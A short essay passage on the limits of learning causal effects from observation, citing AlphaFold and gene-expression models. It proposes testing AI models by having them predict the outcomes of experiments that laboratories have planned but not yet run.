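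None of these AI systems worked out the effects of an entirely new kind of intervention solely by observing an undisturbed system. AlphaFold learned from protein structures determined in laboratories, and the gene models did best when trained on data from cells that researchers had already disturbed. Nobody had moved the planets, but so few forces affect their motion, with so little interference, that observing several of them was nearly as good as an experiment. Observation is a much weaker substitute for experiment in cells, where many more processes interact.

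Predicting the results of experiments that haven't happened yet might be a better test than training on old books. Laboratories could describe the experiments they plan to run over the next year, and the strongest current models could predict the results in advance. The models could learn from everything people have written up to the present, because no later knowledge would exist to leak into their training data. Researchers could then compare how well the models do when a similar experiment is already in the literature and when none is.
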